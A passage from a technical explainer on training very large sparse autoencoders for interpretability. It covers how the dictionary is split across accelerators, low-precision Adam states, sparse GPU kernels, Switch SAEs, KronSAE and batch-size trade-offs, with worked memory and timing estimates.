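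With eight slices, the list has 512 candidates per token and takes 32 MiB per batch at 16 bits per value, an eighth the size of the reconstructions. But it grows with the number of slices, and at 64 slices it is as large as the reconstructions.

Gao and colleagues shortened the candidate list by letting each slice submit at most twice the number of selected latents it holds on average, a capacity factor of 2. With $k = 256$ on eight slices, each slice holds 32 of the selected latents on average and may submit 64 candidates, so the list has 512 entries per token instead of 2,048. If one slice holds 70 of the true top 256, it can still submit only 64, and the next-largest candidates from other slices replace its weakest six. The token still has 256 active latents, but its reconstruction is probably slightly worse, and the six dropped latents miss a training example.

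With these numbers, only about one token in eight million would overflow any slice if the selected latents fall on the slices at random. Random placement is plausible because the latents start from random directions. The count on one slice would then have a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 5.3. With the example run's $k = 64$, each slice holds eight selected latents on average and can submit up to 16. About 1.4% of tokens would overflow at least one slice, but only about 0.03% of the selected latents would drop out.

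The same limit of twice the average is riskier with many slices. With 512 slices, 256 selected latents average half a latent per slice, so the limit is one. If it applied to each token separately, about 21% of the true top 256 would drop out because they shared a slice with a stronger latent. Applying it to the whole batch would avoid the problem, since a slice could contribute more candidates for one token and fewer for another. Gao and colleagues don't say which they did, but they do say that shortening the list further would have required changes to NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, whose all-gather collects a block of the same size from every accelerator.

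OpenAI's loss also includes a term that trains the strongest dead latents, typically 512 per token, to reconstruct the remaining error. A sharded version must therefore select latents a second time and sum a second set of partial reconstructions.

*Spark Transformer* (2025) describes two ways to select the largest values in a sharded layer of a language model with less communication. In the first, the accelerators exchange only the mean and variance of their values, then each calculates the same cutoff from the combined statistics. For an SAE, this cutoff would have to separate the top 0.006% of a million pre-activations from the rest, and a cutoff calculated from the mean and variance is unreliable that far into the tail unless the distribution has a very regular shape. In the second, each of $m$ accelerators keeps about $k/m$ of its own largest values, with no exchange. In the example run,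 if each of eight slices kept its eight largest latents, about 13% of the selection would be wrong.

### OpenAI's 512 slices

OpenAI split its 16-million-latent SAE 512 ways, which leaves about 32,768 latents on each accelerator. It can hardly have needed that many accelerators just to store the parameters. GPT-4's activation width is not public, but at a width of 4,096, all five sets of numbers would take 2.5 TiB at 32 bits, or 5 GiB per accelerator. At four times that width, they would take 20 GiB per accelerator. The pre-activations for OpenAI's usual batch of 131,072 tokens add about 8 GiB per accelerator at 16 bits. OpenAI probably also wanted the speed, because it had 40 billion tokens to process. At the speeds assumed above, the arithmetic for a slice of 32,768 latents still takes longer than the network communication.

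Gao and colleagues say that fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), like pipeline parallelism, is inapplicable because an SAE has too few layers. Under FSDP, each accelerator stores a slice of each layer's parameters but processes its own part of the batch with the full model. It collects the rest of a layer's parameters from the other accelerators just before using that layer and discards them afterwards.

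In a 36-layer model, FSDP can collect the next layer's weights while the current layer computes, and each layer is a small part of the model. An SAE's encoder is half the model, so in the example run every accelerator would have to collect 16 GiB of encoder weights with no earlier layer to compute in the meantime. Total traffic would be at least as large as under ordinary data parallelism. FSDP would still make the example run fit on eight H100s, though it would leave them waiting for the network, so "inapplicable" is a little strong.

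OpenAI found that it could overlap computation with copying data from host memory to the GPUs and with combining encoder gradients from different replicas, but the improvement was small.

### DeepMind's rule for choosing a layout

Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind used as much data parallelism as possible for SAEs with 16,384 latents and as much tensor sharding as possible for all wider ones. Traffic between chips doesn't explain the choice for the smaller SAEs, because with DeepMind's batches of 4,096 tokens, data parallelism combines eight times as many numbers across chips as tensor sharding does, even at 16,384 latents.

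Tensor sharding requires copying all 56 MiB of a Gemma 2 9B batch of activations from the host computer's memory to each of eight chips, while data parallelism copies only 7 MiB to each. In a small SAE, the update step is so short that copying the full batch takes longer.

With a wide SAE, the update takes long enough for the copying to finish while it runs, and tensor sharding also lets a chip do more arithmetic with each parameter it loads. A chip has to load parameters from its main memory into a small on-chip memory before it can multiply with them. If it processes all 4,096 tokens of a batch instead of 512, it does eight times as much arithmetic with each one.

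Lieberum and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest degree of data sharding at which the transfer from the host takes slightly less time than the update. In the example run, each accelerator would receive 256 MiB per batch, which takes about 5 milliseconds if its link to the host carries 50 GB per second. A step that treats all latents as dense takes about 350 milliseconds, so there is no reason to divide the batch. With 16,384 latents, the step would take only 5.5 milliseconds. At that size, 32-bit activations like DeepMind's would take 11 milliseconds to transfer, and following the rule would mean dividing each batch between two groups of four accelerators.

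DeepMind trained most of its SAEs on eight TPUv3 chips and the widest ones on groups of four or sixteen newer TPUv5p chips. The 45 milliseconds per batch for an SAE with 131,072 latents corresponds to 50.8% of the eight chips' peak speed, according to Lieberum and colleagues. That percentage is high for any training run, but it probably includes a lot of multiplication by zero. A program that skipped the inactive latents could run at a lower percentage and still finish sooner. The usual convention of counting six operations per parameter for each token gives a figure close to the published one. With activations from Gemma 2 9B, this SAE has 0.94 billion parameters, so a batch of 4,096 tokens counts as 23 trillion operations. At 45 milliseconds per batch, that is 513 trillion operations per second, or 52% of the chips' combined peak of 984 trillion.

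### Placing the language model and the SAE on the same GPUs

A team that generates activations during training has to fit the language model on the accelerators too. Llama Scope puts a copy of the language model and a buffer on every GPU, but splits the SAE across all the GPUs. At each step, every GPU draws a small batch from its own buffer, and an all-gather joins these into one large batch that all the GPUs process together. He and colleagues chose this mix because generating activations is slow but takes relatively little memory, whereas training the SAE is fast but needs a lot of memory for its parameters and gradients.

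The scheme would suit the example run on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, because each GPU would hold a 16-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter language model, which takes up about 16 GB, and a 16 GiB slice of the SAE. The all-gather also avoids DeepMind's problem with small SAEs, because the activations are already on the GPUs and travel over the fast links between them. He and colleagues publish no timings comparing the scheme with others.

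The same group has since made its library more general. OpenMOSS's *Models*, part of the library's documentation, describes a grid of GPUs in which one dimension divides the batch and the other divides the latents. It also covers saving and loading, which sharding makes harder. To save an SAE in the common safetensors format, the library first assembles the complete weights on the GPUs, which takes 32 GiB for the example run at 32 bits. It can instead use a distributed format in which each GPU writes its own slice. When loading a safetensors file, each GPU reads only the part it needs.

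Measured comparisons of layouts come from dictionaries that span several layers of a language model. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that splitting such a dictionary by latents used much less memory per GPU and ran faster than data parallelism. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the encoder by latents and each decoder vector by coordinate, so the GPUs exchange active latents instead of partial reconstructions. Even with ordinary dense multiplication, this layout reduced communication time on 128 GPUs from 0.224 to 0.101 seconds per step.

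It should also reduce traffic in a single-layer SAE. In the example run, each accelerator would compute 512 of the 4,096 coordinates of $\hat{x}$ for every token, using the values and indices of all 64 active latents. At six bytes per latent, these come to 12 MiB per batch. In the backward pass, each accelerator has only its own part of the error, so the accelerators must also sum 64 numbers per token, which adds 4 MiB. The total of 16 MiB is a sixteenth of the 256 MiB of partial reconstructions. On eight accelerators, this would save a few milliseconds in a step of at least 70 milliseconds, which is hardly worth the extra code, but the saving could matter a good deal on several hundred.

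### Using fewer bits instead of more accelerators

chanind-goodfire fit a million latents on one GPU and also compared eleven combinations of number formats on one layer of Gemma-2-2b and one layer of Qwen2.5-3B. The main SAEs used BatchTopK with 32,768 latents, about 100 of them active per token, and trained on 500 million tokens.

Storing the parameters in 16 bits and running the matrix multiplications in 8 bits did no measurable harm. Storing Adam's running averages in fewer than 16 bits did, but only on unusually large activations. In Gemma-2-2b, activations at the first position of a sequence have 13.7 times the norm of ordinary ones. The SAEs did not see these positions in training, and the table compares how badly they reconstructed them with the results of an SAE trained in full precision. The last column gives the peak memory for a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on the same model,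 with batches of 4,096 tokens.

| Parameters | Adam's averages | Relative error on first positions | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 1.0 | does not fit |
| 16-bit | 32-bit | 0.99 | – |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.22 | 54.4 GiB |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 45.5 GiB |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integers | 23.5 | 45.5 GiB |
| 16-bit | 4-bit integers | 24.4 | 77.3 GiB |
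| 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 65.7 | 45.5 GiB |

All the memory figures rely on recomputing intermediate results, 65,536 latents at a time. The 4-bit averages need more memory than the 8-bit ones because the optimizer library expands them all to 32 bits at once during each update.

Running averages are vulnerable to rounding because they change slowly. With the usual settings, Adam's average of the squared gradient moves only a thousandth of the way towards each new value. Suppose the stored average is 1.00 and the new squared gradient is 2.00. The average should become 1.001, but if the nearest values the format can store are 1.00 and 1.01, ordinary rounding returns it to 1.00. This can happen at every step, leaving the average stuck. Stochastic rounding would choose 1.01 one time in ten and 1.00 otherwise, which gives the right result on average. In the Goodfire tests, it removed most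 of the damage while adding about 1.6% to the time per step and using no extra memory.

This explains why low-precision averages can go wrong, but not why the damage appears only on large activations. chanind-goodfire tested whether the cause was that the SAEs hadn't been trained on these tokens. On another excluded group, whose activations were *smaller* than usual, every format came within about a quarter of full precision, so exclusion from training alone can't be the cause. However, all the large activations in the test were also excluded from training, and an SAE trained on them might have avoided the damage. On Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit averages raised the error on first positions by a factor of 5.6, although those activations are even larger, at 55 times the ordinary length.

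The failure may not matter much for many projects. DeepMind and the Llama Scope team left special start-of-text tokens out of their training data, and OpenAI scaled every activation to the same length, which removes large inputs. The failure matters more to a team that wants to run its SAE on every position, since each sequence begins with one of these large activations.

Using 8-bit averages barely changed scores on the probing tests in SAEBench, the standard benchmark. In these tests, simple classifiers use a few latents to recognise things like the topic of a text. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, and 8-bit averages lowered them by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, well within the noise. With 4-bit averages, they fell by 0.0055 and 0.0082, a statistically significant drop on both models. But two runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084, so these tests could easily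 miss a small loss of quality. Explained variance on ordinary tokens fell slightly with 8-bit averages, from 0.815 to 0.806. That is about half of what Koriagin and colleagues gained by doubling a dictionary from 64,000 to 128,000 latents, although on a different language model. If the comparison carries over, a team that uses 8-bit averages to fit twice as many latents loses a good part of the improvement in reconstruction.

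JumpReLU has a separate problem with 8-bit averages. In three runs with the same sparsity penalty, chanind-goodfire got an L0 of 17 in full precision, 70 with 8-bit averages, and 86 with 8-bit averages and stochastic rounding. The cause was the learned thresholds, which moved about 13 times less per step with 8-bit averages than in full precision, so they rose too slowly to switch latents off. Keeping full-precision averages for the thresholds alone largely restored normal behaviour, though this was tested in only one shortened run. The fix takes almost no memory, because a million thresholds need only 8 MiB of averages. Stochastic rounding didn't help, so slow averages getting stuck can't be the whole explanation.

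A bug also made all eleven combinations run out of memory at the same dictionary size at first. The code kept a few small quantities, such as a bias, in 32 bits for safety, and combining any of them with the pre-activations silently converted the entire array to 32 bits. Converting the small quantities to 16 bits beforehand cut peak memory from 42.7 to 22.5 GiB at the old limit and doubled the largest dictionary that fitted. If switching to lower precision doesn't reduce a team's memory use, its code may have the same bug.

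chanind-goodfire recommends 16-bit parameters and 8-bit averages with stochastic rounding. On Gemma-2-2b, though, a million latents also fit on one H100 with 16-bit averages. That takes 9 GiB more and gave a lower error on large activations, so it looks like the better choice wherever there is room. The tests of quality stopped at 524,288 latents.

The example run has activations of width 4,096 instead of 2,304, so it needs more memory. With Adam's averages stored in 8 bits, the parameters, gradients and averages take up 48 GiB. Everything else took up about 18 GiB in the Goodfire run. If that stayed the same, the total would be 66 GiB, which would fit on one H100. With 16-bit averages, the total would be 82 GiB, which would not fit. But a single GPU would need about a month for 8 billion tokens if the time per step grows in proportion to the width. Eight H100s, each holding a slice of the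 dictionary, could keep the averages at 32 bits and use only 12 GiB per GPU for parameters, gradients and averages. They would finish in four or five days if communication added little time.

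## Sparse kernels and the cost of the encoder

Each token in the example run activates 64 of 1,048,576 latents, so a program that multiplies full matrices spends most of its arithmetic on zeros. OpenAI wrote GPU code that skips most of that work, which cuts the arithmetic of a training step to about a sixth. Nearly all the remaining arithmetic is in the encoder, which has to score every latent to find the 64 largest.

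### Six multiplications per step

A dense program does six large matrix multiplications on every batch. In the table, $e = \hat{x} - x$ is again the error on one token, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's pre-activations.

| Multiplication | Result for one token | Can it skip inactive latents? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | $W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})$ | no |
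| Decoder forward | $W_{\text{dec}}\,z$ | yes |
| Decoder gradient | $2\,e\,z^\top$ | yes |
| Latent gradient | $g = 2\,W_{\text{dec}}^\top e$ | yes |
| Encoder gradient | $g\,(x - b_{\text{pre}})^\top$ | yes |
| Pre-encoder bias gradient | $-W_{\text{enc}}^\top g$ | yes, or sum over the batch first |

Each dense matrix multiplication pairs every latent with every coordinate of the activation. In the example run, that takes 2 × 4,096 × 1,048,576, or about 8.6 billion, operations per token. Six of these multiplications over 8 billion tokens take about $4.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

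Four of the multiplications can skip inactive latents. If a latent is inactive on a token, it adds nothing to the reconstruction, and its decoder vector gets no gradient from that token. TopK also passes no gradient back to the latents it zeroed, so for each token the program needs only 64 entries of $g$ and updates only the matching 64 encoder vectors.

The gradient for the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ allows a different shortcut. The program needs only the total over the batch, and

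$$\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^\top g_t = W_{\text{enc}}^\top \sum_t g_t$$

so it can add up the 32,768 vectors $g_t$ and multiply once. This also helps a fully dense program, which then has five big multiplications left. (The 350 milliseconds given earlier for a dense step assumes five.) With sparse code the trick matters less. A batch contains 2.1 million active latents, so skipping zeros would mean reading 2.1 million encoder vectors, while the summed version reads each of the 1.05 million once.

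### OpenAI's two kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs on an accelerator. Gao and colleagues use two kernels for the sparse computation, and both take as input a short list of each token's active latents and their values.

DenseSparseMatmul multiplies a sparse matrix by a dense one. For the decoder's forward pass, it works roughly like this:

```
for each token t, in parallel:
    total = b_pre
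    for j = 1 to k:
        i = index[t, j]              # an active latent
        total += value[t, j] * decoder[i]
    reconstruction[t] = total
```

The same kernel computes the decoder and encoder gradients, with the loop order reversed. For each latent, it computes a weighted sum of the error vectors (for the decoder) or input vectors (for the encoder) of the tokens on which that latent fired. In the example run, the average latent fires on two tokens per batch, but popular latents fire on thousands, so many parallel threads have to add to the same gradient at once. A program can do these additions one at a time, which is slow, or sort the list by latent first.

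MatmulAtSparseIndices computes a product of two dense matrices, but only at chosen positions. It supplies the latent gradient:

```
for each token t and each j = 1 to k, in parallel:
    i = index[t, j]
    g[t, j] = 2 * dot(error[t], decoder[i])
```

A dense program would compute 1,048,576 dot products here for every token and throw away all but 64.

Both kernels need the decoder in an unusual layout. Deep-learning libraries normally store this matrix with one row per output coordinate, which puts consecutive weights of one latent 2 MiB apart in the example run. A GPU fetches at least 32 bytes at a time, so it would use only two bytes of each fetch. Gao and colleagues store the matrix transposed, so each latent's 8,192 bytes are contiguous and the GPU can read them in a few wide fetches.

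### The sixfold limit

With sparse kernels, each of the four sparse multiplications takes $2dk$ operations per token instead of $2dn$, and the offset's gradient takes $2dn$ once per batch. The saving in arithmetic is therefore

$$\frac{6}{1 + 4k/n + 1/B}$$

where $B$ is the batch size. For the example run this is 5.998. No amount of extra sparsity can push it past six, because the encoder's forward pass stays dense.

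The total falls from $4.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations for the dense version to about $6.9 \times 10^{19}$ for the sparse one. At 500 trillion operations per second, the speed assumed so far, one accelerator would need 9.5 days for the dense version and 1.6 days for the sparse one. An A100 running at its peak of 312 trillion would need 15 days and 2.5 days, respectively. Real code is slower. The Goodfire timing in the previous section implied about a month on one H100.

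Operation counts also understate how long the sparse multiplications take. For each active latent, the GPU reads a vector of 8,192 bytes and does 8,192 operations with it, or one operation per byte. At the assumed speed, an H100 could do about 150 operations in the time it takes to read a byte from its main memory, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for data. With the dictionary split over eight GPUs, a sparse multiplication takes up to 0.64 milliseconds and a dense one takes 70 milliseconds. Even at its slowest, the sparse multiplication is about 110 times faster, although it needs 16,384 times fewer operations.

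By the same estimate, a sparse multiplication is faster than a dense one by a factor of roughly $n/(150k)$ for large batches. With $n = 65{,}536$ latents and $k = 64$ active, this is about seven. With 16,384 latents and 100 active, it is close to one, so the sparse code is hardly worth writing.

Adam also updates all 8.6 billion parameters at every step, whichever latents fired. At 32 bits per number, reading and writing the parameters, gradients and optimizer state takes about 9 milliseconds on the eight GPUs. Including the multiplications, a step takes about 82 milliseconds with sparse kernels and 431 without, so the speedup is closer to fivefold.

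Gao and colleagues also write that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales. This can exceed the limit of six because that limit counts only multiplications, while their comparison covers the whole system, including how they split the SAE across GPUs. A naive implementation also writes and rereads enormous arrays of zeros, and it fits only smaller batches in memory, which leaves less room for parallelism.

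### Where the memory goes

Gao and colleagues report that the pre-activations take up much of the memory once the program skips the zeros. In the example run, they fill 64 GiB (the 69 gigabytes given earlier), or 8 GiB on each of eight accelerators. A dense program may hold four arrays of this size at once, for the pre-activations, the latents and the gradients of both. A sparse program replaces all but the pre-activations with lists of at most about 12 MiB each. For OpenAI's largest SAE, the pre-activations total 4 TiB across the 512 slices if each slice processes the whole batch.

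The easiest remedy is to process the batch in pieces. With 4,096 tokens at a time, the example run's pre-activations take up 8 GiB in total. The program adds up the gradients from eight such pieces and then updates the parameters once. TopK chooses latents separately for each token, so the result is the same apart from rounding. BatchTopK would choose within each piece, which changes the selection slightly. Rereading the encoder adds little time, about 2.6 milliseconds per piece on a single H100, compared with 70 milliseconds for the piece's arithmetic. EleutherAI's training library works this way. Its documented example splits every minibatch in two before the encoder and accumulates gradients over eight minibatches.

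A more thorough remedy is fused selection, in which one kernel computes the pre-activations and selects the largest. It processes the dictionary in small blocks, keeps each block's pre-activations in fast on-chip memory, and writes out only the candidates for the top 64. The backward pass doesn't use the discarded pre-activations. But if training includes a loss for dead latents, the kernel must also select the latents for that loss before discarding the pre-activations.

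### Selecting the largest latents quickly

Selecting the largest values can take longer than the matrix multiplication that produces them. Most of an accelerator's arithmetic capacity is in units that only multiply matrices, and selection has to run on the much weaker general-purpose units. Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025) measured this on a layer of Gemma 2 9B in *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K*. On an A100, an exact search for the largest 2% of the layer's hidden values took 4.8 times as long as the multiplication that produced them, and on a TPUv5e it took 27 times as long.

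The A100 ratio, if it held for an SAE, would undo most of OpenAI's saving. A dense step would take 6 + 4.8 units of time and a sparse one 1 + 4.8, so sparse kernels would make training less than twice as fast. The ratio may well differ when selecting 64 values out of a million, but a team that installs sparse kernels and sees little improvement should time its selection step first.

Samaga and colleagues speed up selection by accepting a few mistakes. Their method divides the values into buckets, keeps the largest few from each, and sorts only those. It misses some of the true top $k$ when more of them fall into one bucket than the method keeps. An older version kept only one value per bucket, which requires far more buckets for the same accuracy. In the example run, suppose the top 64 latents fall into buckets at random. With 128 buckets and four values kept from each, there are only 512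 candidates per token to sort, and about 0.03% of the true top 64 are lost. With one value kept per bucket, the same accuracy would take roughly 96,000 buckets. OpenAI accepted a similar kind of error when it shortened the candidate lists that its GPUs exchange.

The first stage can run inside the matrix multiplication, on general-purpose units that would otherwise be idle. According to Samaga and colleagues, an A100 can do about 16 simple operations during a dot product of 128 numbers. A dot product of width 4,096 takes 32 times as long, which allows about 500 operations, plenty to track the top four values in a bucket. In their fused version, selection took less time than the multiplication on the Gemma layer, and the two together ran 6.7 times faster than with JAX's existing approximate method. They wrote the fused version for TPUs and did not test it on SAEs.

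*Flash-SAE* (2026), one developer's project, applies fused selection to an SAE with 65,536 latents and $k = 64$. Its decoder is 13.6 times faster than the standard PyTorch version, but the full forward pass is 1.78 times faster. The encoder and decoder do the same amount of arithmetic in a dense forward pass, so speeding up the decoder alone by a factor of 13.6 would make the pass about 1.86 times faster. The fused encoder therefore apparently saved no time. The forward pass used 25% less memory. The benchmark used batches of 1,024 tokens, for which the weights take up eight times as much memory as the pre-activations, so the percentage saved should be higher with larger batches.

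### Other kernels from 2025 and 2026

Most other new kernels speed up the decoder. Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance compared three of them in a dictionary that spans 36 layers, with the encoder and decoder divided among 128 GPUs as described in the previous section. Putting the active latents back into an array of mostly zeros and doing a dense matrix multiplication took 0.552 seconds per step. Copying out the decoder vectors of the active latents and then summing them took 0.436 seconds. PyTorch's embedding_bag, which looks up, scales and sums the vectors in a single operation, took 0.355 seconds.

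The difference between the last two comes largely from memory. Copying out the vectors first creates a temporary array, which would take 16 GiB in the example run (32,768 × 64 vectors of 8,192 bytes each). *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) includes a short PyTorch listing that does this for clarity. This method is fine for checking a fast kernel's output but a poor choice for a large run.

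Balagansky and colleagues started from OpenAI's published code and computed the squared error inside the decoder kernel, which avoids writing the reconstruction to memory and reading it back. This made a training step 5% faster and left peak memory unchanged. They report a batch size of 64 tokens for this test. The arithmetic for a batch that small takes well under a millisecond of the ten-millisecond step, so the result mostly reflects the time spent moving weights and may not carry over to large batches. The same group's released code, T-Tech's *Flex SAE Kernels*, includes more useful timings that compare its kernels with compiled PyTorch.

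| Source | What they timed | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | whole step, 36-layer dictionary | 1.025 s | 0.355 s | 2.9 |
| T-Tech | decoder, 65,536 latents, $k = 64$ | 11.7 ms | 6.3 ms | 1.9 |
| T-Tech | decoder, 65,536 latents, $k = 128$ | 18.9 ms | 8.0 ms | 2.4 |
| Balagansky and colleagues | step, compared with OpenAI's kernel | 10.48 ms | 9.92 ms | 1.06 |
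| *Flash-SAE* | forward pass | – | – | 1.8 |

Part of Zhuo and colleagues' gain comes from their new way of dividing the dictionary, which alone cut the step time to 0.552 seconds.

*Speeding up JumpReLU SAE inference with custom Triton*, a post about running trained SAEs, compares the speed of sparse and dense decoders on batches of 32 tokens, with 65,536 latents. (Triton is a language for writing GPU kernels.) The sparse kernel was 12.8 times faster than dense multiplication with 64 active latents per token and 1.7 times faster with 1,024, but slower with 4,096. Memory traffic explains why the sparse kernel loses its advantage. For such a small batch, the dense version reads each of the 65,536 decoder vectors about once, while the sparse version reads one vector per active latent per token. At 4,096 active latents per token, the sparse version makes 131,072 reads, about twice as many as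 the dense version.

These timings leave out the work of listing the active latents. JumpReLU activates a different number of latents on each token, so the program must either count them before it reserves memory, which makes the CPU wait for the GPU, or reserve a fixed amount and risk dropping some. Including the counting reduced the speedup from 12.8-fold to 1.9-fold. Reserving a fixed amount of memory without checking for dropped latents gave a 7.0-fold speedup. TopK avoids this choice because it activates exactly $k$ latents on every token.

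### Switch SAEs

To cut compute by more than a factor of six, a team has to shrink the encoder's forward pass. In 2024, Gao and colleagues suggested combining SAEs with mixture-of-experts, a language-model design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. They expected this to make much larger SAEs possible.

A Switch SAE follows this plan. It divides the dictionary among $E$ small SAEs, called experts, and adds a router, a small matrix with one row per expert. For each activation, the program does the following:

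1. The router computes a score for every expert and turns the scores into probabilities.
2. The activation goes to the most probable expert, which encodes it, keeps its own $k$ largest latents and decodes them.
3. The program multiplies the result by the expert's probability and adds the offset.

The last step multiplies the expert's output by its probability so that the router gets a gradient to learn from, which the choice of expert alone doesn't provide. An extra penalty keeps the router from sending everything to a few experts.

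The encoder now scores $n/E$ latents per token, and the router scores $E$ experts. With 64 experts, the example run would score 16,384 latents instead of 1,048,576. The sum $n/E + E$ is smallest when $E = \sqrt{n}$, so in principle the computation per token could grow with the square root of the dictionary size. The example run would then have 1,024 experts with 1,024 latents each, and would compute 512 times fewer scores per token.

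Much of this saving would disappear in practice. With 64 experts, the encoder's time per step falls from 70 milliseconds to 1, but the sparse multiplications still take up to 2.6 milliseconds and Adam takes 9. The whole step would be six or seven times faster, rather than 64. Training would also consume about 20 GiB of activations per second, which few storage systems can supply. In the S3 project described earlier, standard download tools were too slow even for a much smaller Switch SAE. A team that generates activations during training would gain even less, because running the language model takes about 60 times as many operations per token as the expert's encoder.

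Memory use doesn't shrink, since every expert needs its parameters, gradients and running averages, but communication should become simpler. If each accelerator holds complete experts, one accelerator can select a token's latents and compute its whole reconstruction without comparing candidates or summing partial results across accelerators. However, the accelerators have to send activations to one another, and some will have more work than others whenever the router's choices are uneven.

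Quality suffers mainly from duplication. A token sent to one expert can't use latents from any other, so a concept that turns up in many kinds of text needs a latent in many experts. Suppose only 1% of the example run's dictionary, about 10,500 latents, is so general that all 64 experts need a copy. Those copies would fill 64% of every expert, leaving much less room for the rare concepts that justify having a million latents. They would also make the dictionary harder to interpret, since someone looking for the comma latent would find up to 64, each firing on a fraction of the commas.

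The experiments that introduced Switch SAEs compared Switch and ordinary TopK SAEs of many sizes with $k = 32$. For the same training compute, the Switch SAEs reconstructed activations better. When both kinds trained until they stopped improving, a Switch SAE needed more latents in total to reach the same error, although the gap narrowed as the SAEs grew. Switch SAEs therefore suit a team limited by compute rather than memory. The example run on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has spare memory, so it could hold some duplicate latents. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) proposes a multi-expert SAE with more diverse and specialized experts to reduce this duplication.

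### KronSAE

Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, keep a single dictionary and build its latents out of shared parts. Their KronSAE divides the dictionary into $h$ groups, which they call heads. Each head has $a$ "base" detectors and $b$ "extension" detectors, and every pair of one base and one extension makes a latent. The dictionary therefore has $n = hab$ latents. If the base detector gives a score $u$ and the extension a score $v$, the latent's value before TopK is

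$$\sqrt{uv} \text{ if both scores are positive, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The latent behaves like a logical AND of a base detector and an extension. In one trained head, a base detector responded to the suffix "-like", to spiritual ideas and to words for directions. Pairing it with an extension that responds to directional and regional terms produced a latent for geographical directions alone. Other extensions isolated the base detector's other meanings.

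The encoder needs only $h(a+b)$ dot products per token, so its cost relative to an ordinary encoder is

$$\frac{h(a+b)}{hab} = \frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}.$$

With four detectors of each kind, the encoder is half the size. The example run would have 65,536 heads and score 524,288 detectors instead of 1,048,576 latents. The smaller encoder also reduces the memory for parameters, gradients and Adam state by a quarter, or 32 GiB. The program still computes all 1,048,576 combined scores for each token, so it needs the same 64 GiB to store them unless it selects latents while computing the scores.

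Kurochkin and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, mostly for 250 million tokens. They report that KronSAE can remove more than 40% of the encoder's arithmetic while losing less than 1% of explained variance. KronSAE reconstructed activations as well as an ordinary TopK SAE when $a = 1$, meaning one base detector per head. But according to the formula, the encoder then does slightly more arithmetic than an ordinary one.

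The fairer comparison is with a smaller ordinary dictionary, which would also save 40% of the arithmetic. In the replay experiments by Koriagin and colleagues, halving a dictionary from 64,000 to 32,000 latents lowered explained variance by only 0.004 after 128 million tokens and by 0.020 after 640 million, on a different language model. KronSAE's loss of just under 1% after 250 million tokens could therefore be better or worse than the loss from using a smaller dictionary. Kurochkin and colleagues say that KronSAE *matches* strong baselines for a given amount of compute, and they treat the reduced arithmetic as a side benefit.

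The stronger case for KronSAE is interpretability. Scores on automated tests rose with the number of base detectors per head, and KronSAE variants tended to do better on SAEBench's measures of feature absorption. The Kron encoder's effect on explained variance depended on the activation function. With 32 active latents, the encoder barely changed explained variance for TopK (from 0.809 to 0.814) but lowered it for JumpReLU (from 0.813 to 0.790).

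The KronSAE encoder also works inside a Switch SAE. With eight experts, the combination reconstructed activations as well as a plain Switch SAE in most configurations and better in some. Using four detectors of each kind would halve the remaining encoder computation. Nobody has published a KronSAE with anything like a million latents, so using one for a large run without testing it at intermediate sizes would be risky.

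### Leaving out the encoder

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reduces the encoder's connections in another way, by computing each latent from only a few fixed coordinates of the activation (seven in one version). For activations of width 4,096, using seven coordinates would cut the encoder's arithmetic almost 600-fold. The speedup would be much smaller, though, because the matrix units can't be used to gather scattered numbers.

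*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) drops the learned encoder. Its method, BeFOND, starts from a guess about which latents are active and improves it step by step. At each step it compares the reconstruction with the activation, so when one latent explains part of the activation, the estimates for overlapping latents fall. On Gemma-2-2B with 524,000 latents, BeFOND needed about 6 million training tokens to match DeepMind's SAEs of the same width on SAEBench's probing tests, while DeepMind used 8 billion.

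BeFOND does far more arithmetic per token than an SAE. During inference every latent has some probability of being active, so sparse kernels don't apply, and each step takes two multiplications the size of a full encoder pass. But BeFOND uses 1,300 times fewer tokens. Ignoring dictionary updates, it would use less arithmetic in total than an SAE with sparse kernels if it needed fewer than about 670 steps per token.

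The comparison may favour BeFOND, because probing scores can level off long before an SAE's latents settle, as other benchmark scores did in tests by Ghosh and colleagues. As with replay, a small set of tokens also contains few examples of rare concepts. Training a dictionary to find them would still require running the language model on billions of tokens, and BeFOND's compute per token would then be a disadvantage.

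## Batch size, learning rate and optimizer settings

Sparse kernels reduce the work per token, so per-step work takes up a larger share of the time. In the example run on eight GPUs, Adam's update of 8.6 billion parameters takes about 9 milliseconds, whether the batch holds 4,096 tokens or 131,072. A larger batch spreads that time over more tokens but gives fewer updates for the same amount of data.

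### What a larger batch saves and wastes

Past the critical batch size, a larger batch hardly improves each update. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, describe it as a compromise between time and compute. In a common approximation, a run with batch size $B$ reaches a given loss after

$$\text{steps} = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad \text{tokens} = T_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

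where $S_{\min}$ and $T_{\min}$ are the fewest steps and tokens that could ever suffice. At the critical batch size, the run needs twice the minimum of each.

The table applies this to the example run with sparse kernels on eight GPUs, excluding communication. The critical batch size of 131,072 is only illustrative.

| Batch size | Time per step | Hours for 8 billion tokens | Extra tokens for the same loss | Hours for the same loss |
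|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 18 ms | 9.8 | 3% | 10.1 |
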